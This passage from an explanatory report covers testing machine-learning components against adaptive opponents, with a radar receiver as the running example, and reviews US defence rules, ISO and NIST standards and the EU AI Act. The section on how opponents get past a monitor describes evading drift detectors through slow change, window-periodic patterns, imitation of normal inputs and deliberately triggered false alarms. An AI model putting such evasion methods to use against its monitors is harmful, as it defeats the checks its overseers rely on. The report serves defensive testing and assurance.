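Reproducing both changes gave the best estimate in most comparisons, but not for the F1 score on loan defaults. Estimates of a repair's value had a lower average error in every comparison when they included the population change.

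In a simulated 12-week case at the music service, repairing the largest fault didn't always help most. In week six, a substantial share of records lacked customer profiles, but restoring them would have helped little. Correcting how the system recorded payment types would have helped most. The method also failed badly once, in week eight, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled. The component's performance dropped sharply, but the estimate didn't show the drop, and the true labels would have arrived 37 days later.

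The faults were artificial, the main experiments assumed that the owner had already identified them, and nobody has yet tried the method in a working system. The method also has no model of an opponent. It could reproduce the radar's move to mode four only because the stored test data include that mode, so it could not reproduce a move to a fifth. It also assumes that people whose unaffected features match will behave as they did before, an assumption that a fraudster has every reason to violate.

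### How opponents get past a monitor

Most drift detectors assume that a change in the data is independent of the deployed classifier. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) identifies this as a weakness that opponents can exploit. One way is to change slowly. If the radar's operators increase their use of mode four by one percentage point a week, its share of the log rises by only about 0.7 points a week. With 100 detections a week, chance variation is several times larger, so a monitor that compares each week with the last will probably miss the shift. A monitor that always compares with the original data would eventually catch it, but would also react to every harmless seasonal change, which is why owners update the reference data.

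Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, prove that monitors using common choices of window can't detect some changes. A monitor that compares two adjacent windows of equal length misses a pattern that repeats once per window, because both windows contain the same mixture of data. When they tested such a pattern, this monitor found no convincing evidence of change anywhere in the data. A monitor with a fixed reference window of a different length detected the pattern easily, so combining monitors can catch some changes that a single monitor would miss.

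Owners sometimes want a monitor to ignore certain changes. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand follows a weekly cycle. One-day windows reacted to weekends, while one-week windows ignored them and mainly detected the leak. An opponent who knows which cycles the owner has chosen to ignore could hide a change inside one.

Opponents can also imitate normal inputs. Suppose a radar's short pulses have always had low frequencies and its long pulses high ones. If the operators switch to short pulses with high frequencies and long pulses with low ones, every test that checks one feature at a time would miss the change, because each feature still has the same values as before. A classifier trained on both features together would detect it.

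For malware, imitation is harder because the file has to get past the classifier and also look ordinary to the monitor. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, measured how often malicious programs evaded both. With the largest changes they allowed, the classifier alone accepted 95 to 100 percent of the malicious programs. When a drift detector also sent the 500 most unusual programs to an analyst, increasing already large changes could reduce the share that evaded both, because the altered programs began to stand out.

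The protection depended heavily on the detector's design. In the tests on Windows programs, the improved version of Transcend was much easier to evade when it used the malware classifier's internal representation than when it used that of a separately trained network. A monitor that relies on the component's representation of the inputs may be fooled by the same inputs. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar trade-off, in which larger changes fooled the classifier more often but left clearer signs of drift.

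Finally, an opponent can set off the alarm on purpose. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) warns that if the component retrains after each alarm, false drift can mislead it or cancel its adaptation to a real change. Even without retraining, the owner may respond to repeated false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive. Suppose the radar's operators use mode four in short bursts when nothing is at stake, and the owner therefore raises the alarm threshold from eight to 15 detections in 100. The chance of catching mode four's later rise to 20 percent of use then drops from 96 to 35 percent per window.

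### A monitor, a switch and a fallback

An alarm helps only if it triggers a response. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks a complex component during operation, and a switch transfers control to a simpler fallback when the monitor raises an alarm. The aircraft's receiver could use its learned component in normal operation and fall back on a conventional threat library. Engineers can test or verify the fallback more thoroughly because it is simpler, but the design's safety also depends on the monitor and the switch.

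Testers should measure how often the monitor misses a harmful shift, how often it raises a false alarm, and how long it takes to detect a shift. If the receiver detects the radar five times per flight, a monitor that uses a window of 100 detections needs data from 20 flights. It can help an air force decide which software to use next month, but it is too slow to protect an aircraft during a single encounter. Protecting the aircraft requires a monitor that checks individual signals, and the fast methods in the aerial-image tests were weak. Testers also have to attack the monitor and the component together, since an input that fools one may not fool the other.

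Testers should check the switch's timing and what happens when it fails. For example, the switch should have a defined default in case the monitor crashes. If the monitor's score hovers around the threshold, the switch may alternate rapidly between the component and the fallback, and neither may finish identifying a signal. A common remedy is to require a clearly lower score before switching back to the component. Testers should also check that the fallback receives the information it needs when it takes over partway through an engagement.

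An average score from ordinary conditions is not enough to evaluate the fallback, because the fallback will mostly operate in unusual conditions. Suppose the fallback library detects 75 percent of signals in mode four and 90 percent in the other modes, while the learned component detects 60 percent in mode four and about 98 percent in the others. If the radar's operators raise mode four to 20 percent of use, the monitor's alarm is justified, but switching to the library would lower the average detection probability from 90.5 to 87 percent. The library has the higher average only when mode four exceeds about 35 percent of use.

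But if the operators can choose any mix of the four modes, the library guarantees at least 0.75 and the learned component only 0.60. The right setting for the switch therefore depends on how quickly the operators can change modes compared with how quickly the monitor can respond. The library may not help at all against a fifth mode, and the safest fallback might be to report an unknown emitter and let the crew decide.

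### When to retest, roll back or withdraw

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. The 2025 survey by Leest and colleagues gives the example of a website that suddenly records fewer visits from young users. Three different causes could produce the same drift statistic. A marketing campaign aimed at older customers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the engineers can wait. A competitor may have changed how young users behave, which calls for retraining. Or a fault may have corrupted the records, which means repairing the pipeline.

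A change in the inputs alone is a good reason to retest. The owner can reweight the stored results to match the new mix, collect a fresh labelled sample, and look for new attacks on the component. Retesting takes some effort but leaves the component in service, so an opponent gains little by provoking a retest.

Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, makes sense when errors rose soon after an update and the old version's tests still cover the inputs now arriving. It is a poor response to an opponent who has adapted, because the opponent may already know the old version's weaknesses. It would have helped the simulated spammers, who resumed an old trick after each retraining. Before rolling back, engineers should run the old version on the inputs that the new one got wrong.

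Withdrawing a component is justified when labelled evidence shows more errors than is acceptable for its use and neither the fallback nor an earlier version does better. It may also be justified without such evidence if the inputs have moved outside the tested domain and a single error could be disastrous. The owner can withdraw a component partially, for example by letting the receiver continue to identify radars but not trigger the jammer.

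An opponent may want the component withdrawn, so the more disruptive a response is, the harder its trigger should be to fake. Radar operators can change the mix of modes in the log within a day, but it would be much harder for them to fake a rise in misses that a second, independent receiver has confirmed. Labels may take weeks to arrive, so the owner also needs an interim measure, such as using the fallback only for signals that look unfamiliar. Owners should set these thresholds and measures before deployment, and testers should run adaptive attacks against them, with attackers who know exactly what each alarm will trigger.

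## What do current rules and standards require as evidence?

Few of the tests and safeguards described so far are compulsory. Several rules now call for monitoring or for tests against attacks, but none of those discussed here both requires an adaptive attack and sets a maximum success rate for it. Most let the system's buyer or seller choose the threat model and pass level, so two organisations can follow the same rule and produce very different evidence.

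The most detailed rule for a military receiver is the Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers operational and live-fire tests of systems that use AI. Live-fire tests measure how well a system survives attack and how much damage a weapon does.

### Four requirements and an adaptive opponent

The manual distinguishes four sets of data: training data, validation data, test data that developers share with the testers, and independent test data. The independent test data must have no examples in common with the other sets, and testers must withhold it from the developers. Developers can adjust the component to the test data they have seen, whether or not they mean to, so only a score on the independent test data is protected against this.

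Withholding the data protects much less against an enemy. The independent data have to use pre-existing scenarios, such as those the department uses for defence planning. The enemy in such a scenario can't have reacted to the component, so the test measures performance on P rather than on Q(f), the distribution that matters. A receiver could pass in such a scenario and still fail once the real operators switched to mode four. The manual also calls for the independent data to include unfamiliar examples and to grow over time. Testers can therefore add new attacks as they find them, but attacks found against one version may be weak against the next.

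The manual requires live-fire tests to include evasion, data poisoning and attempts to get information out of the system by querying it. It doesn't specify what the attacker knows, how large the attack budget is, or what success rate is acceptable. A test team could therefore comply by running an old attack with its default settings, the kind of weak test that Nasr and colleagues exposed.

The manual is more helpful on access. Testers should work with the programme manager on contract terms that give them the model's architecture, trained parameters and training data, which would let them run a full-knowledge attack. This access covers most of what testers need for an adaptive attack, but the manual lets them decide whether to run one.

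Test organisations must also "enable timely detection of data drift" and support functions that raise an alert, disengage the system or return it to an earlier version. The manual again gives no numbers, so a monitor that needs 20 flights of data might be timely enough for one programme but too slow to be useful for another. The manual also doesn't require testers to attack the monitor itself.

Finally, test plans must record when, how and how often developers train each model, including any training during the test. These records make other evidence usable, though they don't stop an opponent. If analysts discover that an enemy has been contaminating field data since March, they can use the records to identify which versions were trained on those data. They can also identify which version produced each test score, which matters because two training runs on the same data can produce different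 models.

The programme manager must set criteria that trigger further tests after the system enters service, and the test strategy must list the measures that need re-evaluation as the threat changes. Retesting therefore depends on the criteria each programme chooses. If they list only software updates, an opponent's switch to an unfamiliar radar mode would not trigger a test, because the system's software would not have changed. A manager could close this gap by making any unfamiliar radar mode a trigger.

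### What the manual leaves out

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers a receiver that learned to recognise radars from labelled pulses, but not a jammer that learned its techniques by trial and error, even though the manual lists cognitive electronic attack as an example of what these tests address. It also excludes language models. Whether it covers a filter that guards a language model is less clear, because the filter may be a supervised classifier.

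The exclusion can reasonably be defended on the grounds that a detailed procedure for systems nobody knows how to test would produce paperwork with little meaning, and experts still disagree about how to score harmful answers from a language model. But the manual leaves out the systems that the department now wants to adopt fastest.

### The manual's place among the 2024 rules

The manual was still in force in July 2026, when the Department of Defense's official register, *DoD Issuances*, listed it with its original date and no change number. The register included another test manual from February 2026, so it had been updated at least that recently.

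The manual is one of five that accompany Instruction 5000.98, the department's general policy on operational and live-fire testing. DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page from the Pentagon's operational test office, lists the others as covering software, survivability and lethality, test plans, and the validation of simulations. According to webinar slides from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, instructions and manuals set out what is required, and guidebooks give practitioners detailed advice on how to do it. The Department of Defense's warning against interpolating between test points appears in one of these guidebooks, published in 2025.

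The department's Chief Digital and AI Office also published test frameworks in 2024, which are advisory, like the guidebook. They divide the work into tests of the model alone, of the model inside the larger system, of people working with it, and of the whole in operational conditions. This division is useful against an opponent because a weakness can appear at any stage.

### Thirty days to deployment

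The Department of War (2026), as the administration now also calls the Defense Department, ordered a much faster pace in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum of 9 January. The memorandum instructs the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. It also lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

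Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described the same policy in a speech, saying that barriers in areas including test and evaluation "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The board can't waive operational testing before major weapon programmes enter full production, because federal law requires it. But it can presumably waive many of the detailed requirements for withheld data, evasion tests and drift detection, because those appear in a departmental manual. Under the manual, the director of operational testing approves exceptions for systems on that office's oversight list. The memorandum doesn't explain how the board's power relates to the director's, or what evidence should replace a waived test.

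The memorandum argues that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." It calls for units to try new software, report back within days, and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". This is a serious argument when the opponent adapts. If an opponent's radar operators need six months to discover a receiver's weak mode, and engineers replace the receiver's software every three months with a version that has different weaknesses, each version is gone before the operators can find its weak mode. The argument is stronger for publicly released models, because opponents can start probing them on the day of release. A year of testing before deployment would give opponents a year to probe the model before it is used.

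Other evidence supports faster procedures. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (War on the Rocks, 2026) mainly criticises the policy but calls the removal of old barriers long overdue. It reports that a single security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, while some models change every few weeks. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has recommended that weapon-testing policy require iterative tests, digital twins and continuing user input. The department fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations in GAO's report, partly accepted five and rejected one.

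The argument's weak point is its assumption that each update has different weaknesses, since KataGo's retrained versions kept losing to variations of the same attack. Fast feedback from users also misses some errors. A user may notice at once if a language model writes a poor summary, but a receiver's log contains no entry for a radar it missed. Speed therefore seems easier to justify for office work, where people can see and correct mistakes, than for a component that triggers a countermeasure.

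Thirty days may be enough time for a useful test, since ten people working full time could match the hours of attack on Anthropic's production safeguard in about a month. But the attackers have to be trained and ready when the model comes out, and the critics are most persuasive on staffing. War on the Rocks reports that Hegseth cut the operational test office's staff roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that congressional auditors found the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions as of February 2026.

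War on the Rocks adds that the department relies on vendors' own benchmarks. The latest public test figures for Maven, a system that helps identify targets, date from 2024, when it identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Nobody outside the programme can tell whether that gap has closed. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 called for standard test methods and a reserve corps of outside experts, but it did not direct funding for the work or name an office responsible for assurance.

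### The call for an evaluation harness

The Pentagon has started looking for tools that could make fast tests more rigorous. On 11 March 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an evaluation harness, software that runs any vendor's model through the same tests and scores the results. According to the solicitation, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026), the harness should monitor models continuously, simulate damaged networks and carry out "automated red-teaming, including the execution of adversarial prompts and attack patterns." In a second article, Peck quotes the aim of "continuously assessing new models against mission-specific benchmarks as they are released."

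Such a harness would make retesting after each update much cheaper, and the government would no longer have to trust vendors' scores. Whether it could test a system against an adaptive opponent depends on how the red-teaming works. If the harness replays a stored list of attack prompts, it is a static test. If it searches for new prompts and adjusts them based on each model's answers, it comes much closer to what Nasr and colleagues did. The solicitation also calls for benchmarks with "gaming resistance", which guards against vendors who adapt to the test. A benchmark with that protection can still fail to measure how well a deployed model withstands enemies who adapt to it.

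### Civilian standards

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published ISO/IEC 24029, a series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, gives a methodology for formal methods such as the verifiers in the VNN-COMP contest. It helps engineers state a robustness property and choose a suitable method to prove it. Engineers still choose the size of the permitted change and the share of inputs for which the proof must succeed, so following the standard does not guarantee that a network is robust.

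ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a technical specification from 2025, explains how to apply existing international software testing standards to AI systems. It gives testers a common process and vocabulary but does not set a required score. Another part, on red-teaming, was still in preparation in 2025. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current edition of its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and treats generative models separately from those that only predict or classify. A tester can use those categories to write a threat model. The taxonomy also reviews the history of broken defences and concludes that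 developers need to evaluate new ones against strong adaptive attacks. It is voluntary, but of the instruments compared here, it comes closest to the advice of the researchers who broke those defences.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime (Article 15). Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Another article requires them to test the system against measures and pass thresholds that they set themselves beforehand.

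These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postpones the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as machinery.

A provider who substantially modifies a high-risk system must repeat the conformity assessment, which is the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that learns in service, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. An opponent's change of tactics doesn't modify the system, so it doesn't trigger a new assessment. The provider must monitor the system after sale, but this monitoring may not detect the problem.

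Most of the components discussed in earlier sections fall outside Article 15. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it doesn't cover the aircraft's receiver. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. According to the preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure, so a malware scanner would usually fall outside the article too. The largest general-purpose models come under separate rules, which require their providers to conduct and document adversarial testing but, like the Pentagon's manual, don't define how hard the testers must try.

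| Instrument | Adaptive attack | Pass level | Retest after change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101 | Evasion and poisoning tests required, but they need not be adaptive | Set by the programme | Required, with triggers set by the programme |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | No; concerns proofs over a stated set of inputs | Set by the user | No fixed trigger, though a proof covers only the network it analysed |
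| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | No | Set by the user | Left to the test plan |
| NIST taxonomy | Recommended for new defences | None | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Protective measures required, but no particular attack | "Appropriate", with thresholds set by the provider | New assessment after a substantial modification |

The pass level should depend on the application, because a spam filter can tolerate far more failures than a receiver that protects an aircraft. Regulators could still require every organisation to publish its threat model, attack budget and success rate, so that readers could judge how demanding the test was.

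### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

A programme that follows all these rules still produces separate results. An assurance case connects them in a structured argument that a system is dependable enough for a defined use. The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, requires the argument to contain a top-level claim about the system, narrower claims that together support it, and the evidence and stated assumptions on which those narrower claims rest. The standard covers the argument's structure but not the quality of its contents, so a case can conform to it and still be unconvincing.

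Tate's briefing for the Institute for Defense Analyses applies the idea to cognitive electronic warfare. Planners start with the claim that a decision-maker needs and work backwards to the evidence that could support it. They can then see which parts of the claim need flight trials, which need a proof and which need a monitor before paying for any of them. They can also find claims that no planned test addresses.

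Suppose engineers have improved the four-mode receiver until its detection probability in mode four is 0.97, the same as in mode three. They freeze this version and want to claim that it detects the hostile radar with a probability of at least 0.95, whatever the radar's operators do. The detection probability for any mix of modes is at least that of the worst mode, so it is enough to establish 0.95 for every signal the radar can send, which takes five premises.

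| Premise | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The radar has no modes besides the four known ones (weakest premise) | Intelligence reports and recorded signals | The operators may be holding a mode in reserve |
| The receiver detects each known mode well enough | 2,000 fresh signals per mode on the bench, with 60 misses in each | The simulated signals may be too clean |
| The operators can't hide a known mode by altering its signals | A proof over stated ranges of frequency, pulse width and pulse interval, and a full-knowledge attack that found no failure outside them | The attackers may have missed something |
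| Results on the bench carry over to flight | Chamber tests and range flights in every mode | The range has few radars and little background traffic |
| The aircraft carries the version that the testers examined | Training records and a check of the installed software | Somebody may retrain the component without telling the testers |

The second premise is well supported. With 60 misses in 2,000 signals, testers can be 95 percent confident that the detection probability is at least about 0.96 in all four modes at once, provided the signals are independent and representative. That leaves a small margin for differences between the bench and the aircraft. Testing ten times as many signals, with the same share of misses, would raise this lower bound only to about 0.967 and would not strengthen the first premise.

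Suppose reviewers judge that the first premise has an 80 percent chance of being true and each of the other four has a 95 percent chance. If these chances are independent, the probability that all five premises hold is about 65 percent. Raising only the first to 95 percent would bring that to about 77 percent, as would raising the other four to 99 percent instead. The figures are judgements, and real premises are rarely independent, but the programme can use them to see where its next month of work would help most. Here, that is probably intelligence collection, or trials with invented modes, rather than more bench tests.

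The programme can also weaken the claim until the evidence supports it. It could claim 0.95 for the four known modes only, and tell commanders that a fifth mode might go undetected. It could add a fallback that reports any unfamiliar signal as an unknown emitter, though testers would have to show that the fallback detects such signals. It could also make the case expire when a second receiver records a mode outside the list or when engineers retrain the component.

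Assurance cases have failed badly when their writers assumed the conclusion. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, and that the people who prepared it had believed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A case for a learned component can go wrong in the same way, especially if the developer writes it. One remedy is to have an independent team attack the argument as well as the component, starting with the premise marked as weakest, because an enemy who gets around that premise can ignore the other four.
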